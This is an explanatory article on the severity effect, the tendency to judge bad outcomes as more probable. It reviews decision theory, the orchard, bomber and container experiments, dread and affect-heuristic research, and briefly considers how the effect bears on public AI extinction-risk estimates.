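# The severity effect: how bad outcomes affect judged probabilities

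## What the severity effect is and why it is hard to measure

The severity effect is the tendency to judge an event more probable when its consequences are worse, even when the evidence for it is the same. Since the early 1950s, researchers in the psychology of judgment have studied the broader question of whether people's hopes and fears affect their estimates of what will happen.

Suppose two engineers read the same inspection report on a dam, with the same figures for the age of the concrete, the width of the cracks and the height of the water. Anna learns that the valley below is empty pasture. Ben learns that a town of 5,000 people stands there. Each then estimates the chance that the dam will fail within ten years. If a large group in Ben's position gives higher estimates on average than a large group in Anna's, the gap between the averages is a severity effect. In symbols, write J(E,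 e, c) for the probability that people judge event E to have, given evidence e and consequences c. The effect is then

J(E, e, severe) > J(E, e, mild).

E has to be the same event in both judgments. "The dam fails" and "the dam fails and kills people" are different events with different probabilities. The evidence also has to be the same, which is hard to arrange because an event's consequences can be evidence about its probability. Builders usually make dams stronger above towns. If Ben knows this, he could reasonably take the town as a sign of a sturdier dam and give a lower probability than Anna without being biased.

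The definition does not depend on how accurate the judgments are. If the true chance of failure is 5%, and Anna's group averages 3% while Ben's averages 4%, there is still a severity effect even though Ben's group is closer to the truth.

### Probability and utility in decision theory

The case for treating the effect as a mistake comes from the standard theory of rational choice, subjective expected utility, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954. "Utility" here means a number for how good or bad an outcome is for the person choosing. Savage began with states of the world, such as rain or no rain, which the person cannot control and is unsure about, and with outcomes, such as a miserable wet walk. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, this division separates belief from desire: people have beliefs about states and desires about outcomes.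 An act f, such as going out without an umbrella, yields some outcome f(s) in each state s. The expected utility of the act is

U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) · P(s),

where P(s) is the person's probability for the state, u(f(s)) is the utility of what happens in it, and the sum runs over all the states. Probability and utility meet only in the multiplication.

Harris's (2009) doctoral thesis in psychology, *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, works through the umbrella case with numbers. Andy hears that there is a 30% chance of rain. Getting wet has a utility of −100 for him, carrying an umbrella −10, and staying dry without one 0. Carrying the umbrella gives −10 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home gives an expected utility of 0.3 × −100 = −30, so Andy should take it. If he is wearing old clothes, getting wet has a utility of only −20. Leaving the umbrella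 at home then gives −6, so he should leave it. The forecast is 30% in both cases, but the chance of rain above which he should take the umbrella rises from 10% to 50%.

Money works the same way. A 2% chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $20, and a 2% chance of losing $10 is an expected loss of 20 cents. Someone who values money in proportion to its amount should pay up to $20 to remove the first risk and up to 20 cents to remove the second, a hundredfold difference at the same probability. Someone whom a $1,000 loss would ruin may reasonably pay much more than $20, and expected utility theory allows this because the utility of the loss reflects how much it would hurt them. The theory doesn't allow them to raise the 2% to 4% because the loss is large. That would make the expected loss $40 by counting the size of the loss twice, once in the probability and again when the two are multiplied.

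Savage made the separation an axiom, known as P4. If a person would rather stake a small prize on a coin landing heads than on rain tomorrow, they must also prefer heads when the prize is large. The reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the prize does not affect the probability of the events. Without some such axiom, nobody could infer from a person's choices which event that person thinks more likely.

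P4 is a rule about how people ought to choose, and whether they follow it is an empirical question. According to Harris, the psychologist Ward Edwards remarked in 1962 that the mathematics does not strictly require probability and utility to be independent, but that it is hard to see how anyone could apply the model to real decisions if they were not. Harris adds that more consequential decisions have more extreme utilities, so a bias of this kind would probably be largest in the decisions where people most need to be accurate.

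### Credence, judged probability and perceived risk

A credence is a person's actual degree of belief. A judged probability is the number or phrase the person gives when asked, and it can differ from the credence. For example, a doctor whose credence in a relapse is 5% might tell the patient "about 10%" to make sure the patient comes back for a check. The severity effect is a pattern in judged probabilities, since researchers can record those. Whether the underlying credences also shift is a separate question.

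An old way to measure credences is to make people bet. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, describe a version that works like letting one child cut the cake and the other choose. John thinks there is a 25% chance that a certain politician will win re-election. He names a price for a ticket that pays $100 if this happens, and Patrick then decides which of them buys the ticket and which sells it. If John says $10, Patrick can buy the ticket from him, and if John says $40, Patrick can make him buy it. In either case, John expects to lose $15 on average. He can avoid an expected loss only by naming $25, so his price reveals his credence. Pawitan and Lee note that this works only if the sums are small relative to the players' wealth. With large sums, the value of an extra dollar is no longer constant, and dislike of risk affects the price.

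Betting small sums does not remove the problem when the event itself matters to the person betting. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld examined several formal methods of eliciting probabilities from experts, including lotteries and scoring rules, and showed that an expert's other stakes in an event can alter the probabilities these methods produce. Suppose a farmer's credence in a drought is 20%, and a dollar would be worth twice as much to the farmer in a drought as in a normal year because the harvest would fail. The farmer will then pay up to about $33 for a ticket that pays $100 in a drought, and an observer who reads the price as a probability will get 33%. If the drought would be bad enough to make a dollar worth four times as much, the farmer will pay up to $50. The observer would see a large severity effect even though the farmer's credence had stayed at 20%.

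Perceived risk is different again, because it is an overall sense of how dangerous something is and can legitimately combine probability with severity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical meanings of the word. In one, risk is the probability of an unwanted event. In another, it is that probability multiplied by a measure of severity, such as the number of deaths. This has become the standard technical meaning in many disciplines since an American study of reactor safety used it in 1975. So if a survey asks Anna and Ben how great a *risk* the dam poses, Ben should give the higher answer, and this would not be evidence of a severity effect. *Developing a Broadly Applicable Measure of Risk Perception* (Wilson, Zwickle and Walpole, 2019) concluded that a single general question about risk may well capture how severe people think the consequences are and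 how they feel about them, but is unlikely to capture how probable they think the outcome is. Much research on attitudes to hazards asks such general questions, so it can be used as evidence about the severity effect only with care.

Probability neglect is a related phenomenon that is easy to confuse with the severity effect. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that strong fear leads people to overlook probabilities and so to overvalue precautions. A frightened person might pay the same to remove a 1% chance of a disaster as to remove a 10% chance, even without overestimating either chance, because the estimates have little influence on the decision.

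### Why comparing real events does not work

Much of the early research inferred probabilities from choices. Harris points out that choices are weak evidence of judged probability because they also depend on how bad the person finds the outcome. Suppose someone pays $50 to avoid a 2% chance of losing $1,000. They may be treating the chance as 5%, or they may accept the 2% and find the loss two and a half times as bad as the dollar figure suggests. Either would explain the $50. People often do weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, so a researcher who has only the choice can never rule out the second explanation.

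Asking people directly for a number avoids that difficulty but runs into another. Terrible events are usually rarer than mild ones, and people tend to overestimate low frequencies in general, even those of harmless things. This makes it hard to detect a severity effect by comparing estimates for mild and terrible misfortunes. Suppose a minor flood comes to a river town one year in ten and a ruinous flood one year in a thousand, and a resident puts next year's chances at 12% and 1%. The ruinous flood rightly gets the lower estimate, so each estimate has to be compared with the actual frequency. The resident has overestimated the minor flood by a fifth and the ruinous flood tenfold. Severity might explain the difference, but the general tendency to overestimate low frequencies would produce the same pattern on its own.

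The same problem arises with experts' judgments. Harris discusses radiographers' judgments that the psychologist Thomas Wallsten reanalysed in 1981. The radiographers overestimated the probability that a lesion was a malignant tumour and not a benign cyst or a normal variation. Severity could explain this, since malignancy is by far the worst of these possibilities, but malignant tumours are also relatively rare, and a tendency to overestimate the probability of rare things would explain the data equally well. Harris makes the same objection to findings that weather forecasters give too high a probability to severe weather.

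News coverage also makes the effect hard to measure. Newspapers report fatal fires but not smouldering waste bins, so people hear about a disproportionate number of fatal fires. Someone who estimates the chance of a fatal fire from remembered reports will go too high, even if the thought of death has no influence on the estimate. They may be reasoning well from a skewed sample. Differences in what people know are another difficulty. Someone who lives beside a refinery may have good local reasons to think an explosion is likely, and also more reason than most to fear one.

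Researchers could correct some of this if they knew the true probability of each event and everything that each person knew about it, but for most real events they do not. They can instead invent an event, show everyone the same odds, and change only how bad the outcome would be. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) did this with a picture of an apple orchard in *Estimating the probability of negative events*. Participants then have identical evidence, so a systematic difference in their answers must come from the change in the story. However, that change can alter more than the severity, for instance by suggesting that somebody will take precautions.

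### The competing accounts and the case of AI

Those who accept that severity can raise judged probability disagree about why. Some attribute it to dread, the feeling that a hazard is catastrophic and beyond control, which makes the hazard seem more likely. Others attribute it to memory, because extreme outcomes come to mind easily and people mistake this ease for frequency. Harris and colleagues prefer to explain it by asymmetric loss, meaning that people raise their estimates when guessing too low would do more harm than guessing too high. Language researchers point to conversational convention, since a doctor who calls a grave illness "possible" may be softening bad news, and the patient may adjust their estimate upward to allow for this.

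On other accounts, severity lowers judged probability. People may play down the chance of outcomes they do not want, especially outcomes that concern themselves. They may also expect life to go on as usual, or dismiss a catastrophe because it sounds absurd, and so give the worst scenarios too little probability. None of these accounts settles whether severity changes what people believe or only what they report.

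These disagreements bear on the public argument about artificial intelligence, where people often give a probability for the worst imaginable outcome. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic wrote that AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the statement and objects that such figures, which people in the industry call "p(doom)", have no data behind them. AI has never caused a human extinction, so the 10% can't be checked against a base rate, which is a record of how often events of this kind happen. If severity raises judged probabilities, it may well do so for an outcome this bad, but the estimates could equally be too low if people dismiss what sounds absurd.

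Many warnings about AI give no probability, and it is a mistake to infer one from them. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. That phrase could mean 2% or 30%, and he may have chosen it as much for the size of the disaster as for its likelihood. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* calls for making the danger a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This is a claim about how much caution the danger deserves, so a person could sign it while thinking extinction quite improbable.

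The mathematician Tim Gowers keeps the two questions apart in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He explains that he agreed to advise a new institute for AI safety even though he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He did so because the stakes are so high that he wants as many people as possible to think seriously about the question. He estimates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. If he means 0.1 percentage points, the result is the same whether the probability starts at 1% or at 20%.

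## Experiments that change the stakes and keep the odds fixed

The psychologists Pruitt and Hoge attempted an early experiment of this kind in 1965. As Harris describes it, participants watched 24 flashes, each from one of two lights, and then judged how probable it was that Light A would give the 25th. They were also told that a flash from Light A would win or lose them money, anywhere from a gain of 50 cents to a loss of 50 cents. The more they stood to gain from the flash, the more probable they judged it, which is the reverse of a severity effect. Harris suspects, though, that they never believed in the losses. Few people expect to lose money in a psychology experiment, so participants could sensibly have treated a stated loss as evidence that the flash was less likely.

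### The poisoned orchard

Harris and colleagues avoided this problem by using a fictional misfortune that happened to somebody else. Online participants saw a grid of 2,236 small coloured cells and read that each cell was a tree in a farmer's new orchard, grey if its apples were good and yellow if they were bad. A computer program had placed the yellow cells at random, and there were too many cells to count in a reasonable time, so participants had to estimate.

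About half the participants read that a pesticide had made the apples on the yellow trees fatally poisonous, and that the farmer's young daughter often picked apples in the orchard despite his warnings. The rest read that the apples on the yellow trees were sour. Both groups then estimated the chance that the daughter would get a bad apple if she picked one at random from any of the trees. The correct answer for both groups is the share of yellow cells.

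Each person answered for three grids: one with less than 5% yellow cells, one with 50% and one with more than 90%. The answer scale ran from 0% ("absolutely impossible") to 100% ("absolutely certain") in steps of five points. Everyone saw the same three grids but only one of the two stories, so nobody could compare the poisonous apples with the sour ones and adjust their answers to match.

In Study 1, the group with the poisonous apples gave higher estimates on all three grids. The researchers had not expected such an obviously fictional story, about people the participants didn't know, to affect the estimates, so they repeated the experiment with new participants as Study 2. For Study 3, they changed the colours to blue and black, set the share of bad trees at about 20%, 50% and 80%, and made the two stories more alike. In the sour-apple story, as in the poisonous-apple one, a contaminated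 pesticide was now the cause and the father worried that his daughter might eat an apple.

| Study | People analysed (poisonous / sour) | F | p | Partial eta squared | Gap in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 / 33 | F(1, 71) = 7.36 | .008 | .09 | 4.9 (1.3 to 8.4) |
| 2 | 50 / 50 | F(1, 98) = 4.07 | .046 | .04 | 2.6 (0.04 to 5.2) |
| 3 | 115 / 112 | F(1, 206) = 4.13 | .043 | .02 | 3.1 (0.1 to 6.2) |

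The F statistic compares the difference between the two groups with the difference that ordinary variation between people would produce by chance. A value near 1 means the difference is about as large as chance would produce. The p-value is the probability of getting an F at least this large if severity made no difference, and by convention researchers call a result significant when p is below .05. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in people's average estimates that is associated with the story they read, which is about 2% in Study 3.

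Harris gives the group averages only as bars in a chart, but the gap between them follows from the other statistics. If MSE is the thesis's figure for how much people within a group differ, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, then with three estimates per person

gap = √[F × (MSE / 3) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

For Study 1, the MSE is 174.6, which gives a gap of √(7.36 × 58.2 × 0.0553), or about 4.9 points. Weighting the three studies by their precision gives a combined gap of 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 5.0.

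This effect is small. The share of bad trees in the grid influenced the estimates very strongly (F was above 1,100 in all three studies), so people were reading the odds competently and the poison raised their estimates slightly. Since the scale moved in steps of five, a gap of 3.3 points would result if two people in three answered one step higher because of the poison. Whether that matters depends on the starting point. Going from 50% to 53% would rarely change a decision, but going from 4% to 7% nearly doubles the estimate. The gap did not differ significantly between the grids in any of the three studies, although the test came close in Study 3.

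The 3.3-point gap may not apply to much rarer events. The lowest grid had slightly under 5% bad trees, and the scale offered nothing between 0% and 5%. A participant who thought the chance was 2% had to either call the child's death "absolutely impossible" or answer 5%, more than twice what they believed. More people might have rounded up when the apples were deadly, which could explain part of the gap on the lowest grid but not on the others.

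### How fragile the orchard results are

Two of the three p-values are just below .05. In Study 2, the gap was 2.63 points, and it needed to be about 2.59 to be significant. If one of the fifty people in the poisonous group had answered one step lower on each grid, the gap would have shrunk by a tenth of a point, probably enough to make the result non-significant. The case for the effect therefore rests on the three studies together, which are hard to attribute to chance as long as the researchers ran and analysed them as described.

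The researchers also discarded a lot of data. They removed anyone under 18, anyone who gave an age of 90 or more, repeat entries from the same internet address, anyone who took 15 minutes or longer (and so might have counted the cells), and anyone whose three estimates were not in the same order as the three grids. These rules are sensible for an unsupervised online study that took most people under three minutes. But they reduced Study 1 from 100 people to 73, removing ten of the fifty people with the poisonous apples and seventeen of the fifty with the sour ones. That difference could easily be chance. It could also mean that the thought of a dying child made people read more carefully, in which case the remaining groups differed in more than the story. Study 3 went from 271 people to 227, but its F test implies 208, because the 206 in brackets should be two fewer than the number of people.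 In Study 2 the researchers kept recruiting until each group had fifty usable people, which is harmless because the stopping point did not depend on the result.

The wording of the stories may also have contributed to the gap. In Studies 1 and 2, the poisonous version mentioned that the daughter often picks apples in the orchard, and the sour version did not. The question was about a single random pick, so this should not have mattered. But a hasty reader could have estimated how likely she was to get a poisoned apple sooner or later. If 5% of the trees are bad, the chance of getting at least one bad apple is 5% with one random pick and 40% with ten. A few such readers would be enough to move an average by three points. The stories in Study 3 matched more closely, and the gap there was about as large as in Study 2, which makes explanations of this kind less plausible.

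### The bomber plane

Harris then tried a different story in two experiments, Studies 4 and 5 of the thesis. A British bomber is running out of fuel and has to drop its bomb. A picture shows a grey rectangle with a blue river running diagonally across it and a circle in the middle, and the bomb could land anywhere inside the circle. If it lands in the river, it will not explode. In the severe version, the grey area is a densely populated city, and an explosion would kill all the inhabitants. In the mild version, the grey area is empty fields. Participants estimated the chance that the bomb would hit land for three pictures with rivers of different widths.

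In Study 4, severity made no significant difference (F(1, 59) = 0.07, partial eta squared = .001). Harris wondered whether this was because the picture showed an orchard, whose separate trees might lead people to think in frequencies ("so many bad trees out of so many"). People sometimes reason differently about frequencies than about other forms of probability. For Study 5 he therefore laid a grid over the map and told participants that the bomb could land in any of the squares. Severity again made no significant difference (F(1, 108) = 0.48, partial eta squared = .004).

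These experiments lost even more people than the orchard studies. Study 4 went from 100 participants to 61 and Study 5 from 165 to 110, so neither was well suited to detecting an effect of three points. If severity really added 3.3 points in the bomber story, then with samples of this size and people who varied this much, Study 4 would have found a significant effect about one time in five and Study 5 about half the time. Both studies together would have missed it about 40% of the time. By the same reasoning, all three orchard studies together would have been significant less than one time in five, so luck probably contributed to that result.

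Harris instead proposed that severity raises estimates only when somebody can still act on them, since the farmer can keep his daughter out of the orchard but nobody can stop the bomb. The journal article therefore limits its claim to a "controllable event". It includes the three orchard studies and two later ones that vary how much control people have, but leaves out Studies 4 and 5, the first two attempts to find the effect outside the orchard, which both failed. The article does show that the effect can disappear, because severity made no difference in one version of a later study. Adding Studies 4 and 5 to the three orchard studies lowers the combined gap from 3.3 points to between 2.2 and 2.7, depending on which way the small differences in the bomber studies ran, and the 95% interval still excludes zero.

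### Dice and a falling container

Eight years later, Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) ran a larger test in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, a paper mainly about whether people think bad things are less likely to happen to themselves than to others. One of their experiments also varied severity. They recruited 389 US adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do short tasks for pay, and gave each person two new scenarios.

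In the dice scenario, half the participants read that they find $100 in the street, and the other half read that a student called Alex finds it. A rich, arrogant and rude stranger proposes a game: roll a die four times, and if a six comes up at least twice, the stranger gets the money. In the mild version, somebody rolls the die four times and nothing depends on it. The true chance of two or more sixes is 13.2%, since there is a 48.2% chance of no sixes and a 38.6% chance of exactly one.

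In the container scenario, a container will fall somewhere on a map crossed by underground watercourses, and its contents will spread over a circle of a given size. In the severe version, the container holds a poison that will kill thousands of people if the circle touches the water supply. In the mild version, the contents will make the water taste very slightly different.

People gave higher estimates when the outcome was severe (F(1, 385) = 9.87, p ≈ .002, partial η² ≈ .025). The gap was about 5 points, judging by the reported variation in the answers. The researchers also compared statistical models with and without an effect of severity on the estimates. The data favoured the model with the effect by 13 to 1, which they describe as strong evidence.

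This experiment avoids several weaknesses of the orchard experiment. The p-value is well below .05. The researchers deleted repeat entries from the same internet address but otherwise kept everyone in the analysis. People answered on a slider from 0 to 100, so they could give answers between 0% and 5%. They also rated how bad each outcome would be on a scale from 1 to 7. The poisoned water averaged 6.6 and the slightly altered taste 3.1.

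In the dice scenario, the severe question said that if two sixes came up, the money would go to the "very rich, arrogant and rude person", so annoyance at the stranger may have affected the answers as much as the loss did. Most people also cannot work out the odds of two sixes in four rolls in their heads. The average estimate across both versions was 22.9%, far above the true 13.2%, so many participants were probably guessing, and a story can influence a guess more than an estimate made from a grid that shows the answer. Harris and colleagues point out that people can misjudge a chance for reasons unrelated to how bad the outcome is, for instance because black cells stand out more than white ones, so they compared the two versions with each other and not with the true figure.

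The container result makes the bomber studies harder to interpret, because in both stories something falls at random on a map and may kill many people. The effect of severity did not differ reliably between the container and the dice, so there is no sign that the dice alone produced the result. The bomber studies may have been too small to detect the effect. Another possible explanation, which fits Harris's view about control, is that somebody could still cancel the container drop or refuse the stranger's bet, while the bomber had to come down. Participants were not asked whether they had thought of this.

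All these people were estimating the chances of made-up events, and the effect might be larger or smaller when the loss is real. The same team tried a game with a real £5 at stake. Estimates averaged 45.7% with the money at risk and 37.2% without, but severity had no overall effect in an improved version of the game.

### Attempts by other researchers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one group. Harris and Hahn co-wrote both papers, and no outside team appears to have published a direct replication of the orchard experiment.

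The closest thing to a replication record is for a related claim. Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, reported that people judge both good and bad outcomes to be more probable than neutral ones, and suggested that they mistake the excitement of having something at stake for a sign that the outcome will happen. The dice scenario above is adapted from one of his experiments, in which people gambled with $3 of real money. de Molière and Harris (2016), in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*, repeated his work both exactly and in modified form and could not reproduce the results. Their pooled data favoured no effect. The 2017 paper describes a failure to replicate Vosgerau's findings for positive outcomes, so this does not count directly against a severity effect, but it does show that a published effect of the same general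 kind can fail to replicate. It also counts in Harris's favour that he helped to publish a failed replication, given that the bomber studies stayed in the thesis.

More recent work uses more realistic settings, with less control over the odds. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* reports severity effects among weather forecasters in Southeast Asia who worked with real-world information and placed events on a risk matrix, a chart of likelihood against impact. The psychological mechanism still needs testing, according to the paper.

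A proper replication of the orchard experiment would need only 200 to 500 participants to have a 90% chance of detecting the gap, if the true gap is 3.3 points and people vary about as much as in the original studies. The researchers would need to fix their exclusion rules in advance, use identical wording except for the harm, and let people answer in single percentage points. They could also include grids with one bad tree in a hundred or fewer, since there is no evidence of this kind for chances that small.

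## The case that dread raises judged probability

The orchard and container experiments suggest that a worse outcome can raise people's estimates by a few points, but they do not show why. Fear is an obvious possible explanation. A poisoned apple is more unpleasant to think about than a sour one, and people may treat that feeling as a clue to how likely the apple is to turn up. The psychologist Paul Slovic and several colleagues at Decision Research, an institute in Oregon, developed a similar explanation from surveys of public attitudes to hazards that they began in the 1970s.

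People often confuse the claim that dread raises the probability people state with the claim that it leads to probability neglect. A traveller who cancels a flight after a crash might think the next flight has a 5% chance of crashing, which fits the first claim, or might accept that the chance is one in ten million and stay at home anyway, which fits the second.

### What the dread surveys measured

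In the surveys, people rated how risky they considered activities and technologies such as nuclear power, smoking and power mowers. They also rated each hazard on qualities such as how new it was, how much control people had over it, whether it could kill many people at once, and whether they could think about it calmly. Many of these ratings went together. If people saw a hazard as uncontrollable, for example, they usually also saw it as catastrophic and fatal. Slovic and his colleagues applied factor analysis, a statistical method that reduces many correlated ratings to a few underlying dimensions, and named the most important dimension "dread". Nuclear power scored near the top and power mowers near the bottom. The higher a hazard scored, the riskier people considered it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

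A rating of risk can legitimately include severity, so a high rating for a dreaded hazard does not show that dread makes disaster seem more likely. One of the early surveys suggests that people's ratings did include severity. For *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to estimate numbers of deaths as well as rate risks. Students and members of the League of Women Voters both rated nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, yet they gave it the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year. They expected many times more deaths in a disastrous year. Their high ratings therefore seem to reflect how bad an accident could be, not an inflated estimate of the ordinary death toll. They may still have overestimated the probability of a disastrous year, since their estimates of deaths in such a year don't show how likely they thought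 it was.

### The affect heuristic

Slovic's group later proposed a general mechanism for such ratings. In *The affect heuristic*, Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) use "affect" to mean a sense of goodness or badness, which people may feel without being aware of it and which arises almost at once when they read a word like "treasure". In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) write that people's mental images of things carry positive and negative tags, and that people judging a hazard consult these tags because that is easier than weighing pros and cons or recalling many examples. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, a later paper from the group, says that affect can guide judgments of probability.

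In the orchard task, a participant cannot count the yellow cells, so the question has no easy answer. On this account, the story of the poisoned daughter calls up a distressing image. The participant looks for anything that might help to settle on a number, notices a strong sense that something is wrong, and chooses a slightly higher figure. This would happen most when people have little time or information, and they would not need to believe that poison makes yellow trees more common.

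Finucane and colleagues tested the mechanism using the relationship between judged risk and judged benefit. Useful technologies can be dangerous or safe, but societies tend to ban those that are dangerous and useless, so across real hazards risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together. Yet people tend to rate hazards as less risky when they rate them as more beneficial. A single overall feeling behind both ratings would explain this, because a person who likes a technology would rate it as both useful and safe.

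In their first study, 54 Australian psychology students rated the risk and benefit of 23 items, from bicycles to pesticides, on seven-point scales. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, with an on-screen countdown, and the rest had no time limit. The researchers calculated the correlation between the risk and benefit ratings for each item. A negative correlation means that students who saw more benefit in an item tended to see less risk. The average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 under pressure and 0.07 without. This fits the idea that people rely more on feeling when they have little time to think.

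The difference between the groups was less clear when the researchers calculated a correlation for each student instead of each item. The correlations then averaged −0.45 and −0.33, with a p-value of .05 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A test that counted differences in either direction would have given a p-value of about .11.

In the second study, students in Oregon read a paragraph describing only the risks or only the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives, and rated both risks and benefits before and after reading. A paragraph on nuclear power's good safety record lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. It also raised the benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although it did not mention benefits. When a paragraph moved the rating it addressed in the intended direction, the other rating moved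 as the theory predicts in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

Dread should work by making an unattractive thing seem more dangerous, but the results for that direction were the weakest. Students who read that a technology had few benefits should have liked it less and rated it as riskier. On average, they rated natural gas as riskier, but not nuclear power or food preservatives. Neither study measured feelings, so participants could have reached the same ratings by inference, for instance by reasoning that a carefully run industry is probably also productive. Participants also rated how "risky" something was, and a lower rating need not mean a lower judged probability.

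### Dread and the neglect of probability

In 2001 the economist George Loewenstein and three colleagues gave the name "risk as feelings" to the idea that people's emotional reactions to a danger often diverge from their own assessment of it, and that their behaviour then follows the emotion. This can happen without any change in their estimate of the probability. In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2002) applied a similar idea to law and regulation, arguing that probability neglect can lead governments to regulate heavily against very unlikely harms. He notes that some people who refuse to fly after a crash acknowledge that the statistical risk is extremely small.

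The best-known evidence is a 2001 experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, which Sunstein and Zeckhauser summarise. Participants imagined a study that carried a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The median was $7 for a 1% chance and $10 for a 99% chance. Other participants, who imagined losing $20 instead, offered 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance as a 1% chance.

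These payments look like a huge severity effect to anyone who tries to infer beliefs from them. Suppose a payment equals the weight a person gives to the probability, multiplied by the dollar value of avoiding the outcome:

payment = w(p) × v.

The value v is the same at both probabilities, so dividing one payment by the other cancels it. Suppose people give a 99% chance its full weight of 0.99. Then those facing the shock gave a 1% chance a weight of 0.99 × 7/10, or about 0.69, and those facing the $20 loss gave it 0.99/18, or about 0.055. But the experimenters had told everyone the chance, so there is no reason to think that those facing the shock would have answered "69%" if asked how likely it was.

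The flat payments may not show that people ignored the probability. Waiting for a possible shock is unpleasant in itself, and people might pay to avoid the wait. Someone who would pay $6.97 to escape the worry and another $3.06 to escape a certain shock should offer about $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance, which were the medians in the experiment. Sunstein describes a similar motive when he says that some people stay off planes to avoid their own anxiety.

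Sunstein and Zeckhauser looked for the same pattern with cancer from arsenic in drinking water. They asked 67 Harvard law students how much they would pay to remove a risk of either one in 100,000 or one in a million. Half of the versions added that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful. Average offers for the larger and smaller risks were $241 and $59 with the plain description, and $250 and $211 with the vivid one. The vivid description almost removed the effect of the tenfold difference in probability, and again the students knew the odds. But the groups had only 13 to 20 people, and with the vivid description the median offer was higher for the smaller risk ($200) than for the larger one ($100), which suggests a lot of chance variation.

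If dread made people attend less to the odds, the poison in the orchard studies should have raised their estimates on the grid with few yellow cells and lowered them on the grid with many. In the first study, the poison raised estimates on all three grids, so there is no sign that it made people neglect the odds.

### Anti-terror budgets

McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011), in *A policy maker's dilemma*, asked whether people neglect likelihood when they set public priorities. In principle, most people want likelihood to be considered. Of 60 students asked how the US Department of Homeland Security should budget against attacks, 55% chose a balance of likelihood and consequences, and another 27% chose likelihood alone.

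When they rated particular attacks, however, participants judged the more dreadful kind less likely. In one study, 111 students said how much they would blame the government for failing to prevent attacks on landmarks such as the Brooklyn Bridge, and later rated how likely terrorists were to attempt each attack. The students assigned more blame for an attack with a hijacked plane than for one with a truck bomb (3.5 against 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 6), but they thought the truck bomb more likely (4.7 against 3.7 on a scale from 0 to 10). A separate group had rated the plane attack as much more upsetting.

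The researchers then surveyed members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study or practise weighing outcomes by their probabilities. Each member rated 14 possible attacks for budget priority and for either blame or likelihood. On average, a member's budget ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with their blame ratings but only 0.23 with their likelihood ratings. In a further study of 12 attacks with members of the public, average budget priority correlated strongly with severity (0.94) but not significantly with likelihood (−0.41).

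A low correlation between budget and likelihood does not by itself show that people neglected likelihood. If one attack would kill 100,000 people and another 100, the smaller attack would have to be a thousand times as likely to cause the same expected number of deaths. When a list runs from a cyberattack to a nuclear explosion, people could reasonably allocate the budget mostly by severity. The researchers checked whether people weighted severity by likelihood and found no sign of it, but 12 attacks are too few for a sensitive test.

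Their last study gives better evidence. Some participants saw a ranking of how likely the 12 attacks were, supposedly from risk experts. These participants gave budget priority to the more likely attacks (a correlation of 0.67), while the priorities of participants who did not see the ranking were unrelated to it (−0.03). The difference was only just significant on a one-tailed test, and the ranking had no effect on blame. People may therefore fail to consider likelihood because nobody has drawn their attention to it, rather than because fear prevents them from using it.

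This evidence doesn't support the claim that dread raises stated probabilities. If anything, people rated the more severe and upsetting attacks slightly less likely. But it doesn't refute the claim either, because a nuclear explosion is harder to bring about than a truck bomb. People could overestimate its likelihood because they dread it and still rate it less likely than a truck bomb.

### Mood and judged likelihood

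Much better evidence for the claim comes from experiments in which people estimated how often things happen. For *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a short newspaper-style report and then estimate how many Americans die each year from various causes. A report of a tragic death raised the estimates across many causes, and a happy report lowered them. The increase was about as large for unrelated causes as for similar ones, although Johnson and Tversky had expected a story about leukaemia, for example, to mainly raise estimates for cancer. Memory alone can't easily explain this result, because a story about leukaemia should remind people of other cancers more than of floods. People seem to have carried a bad mood from the story into their estimates.

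A frequency estimate is close to a probability, so this experiment supports the dread account much more directly than the risk ratings do. The size of the effect is harder to translate into probabilities. In a country of about 230 million people, as it was then, raising an estimate from 2,000 deaths to 3,000 would raise the implied annual chance of death from one in 115,000 to one in 77,000. That is a 50% increase, but it would be too small to notice on the 0% to 100% scale that participants used in the orchard study.

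Different bad feelings affect judged probability differently. A few weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Jennifer Lerner, Roxana Gonzalez and two colleagues made a national sample of Americans feel either more fear or more anger about terrorism, then asked them for the probability of further attacks and other dangers. The frightened people gave higher probabilities than the angry ones. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, so a general sense of badness cannot explain the difference. This fits an account based on dread in particular, but it complicates the original affect heuristic, in which people rely on how good or bad something feels.

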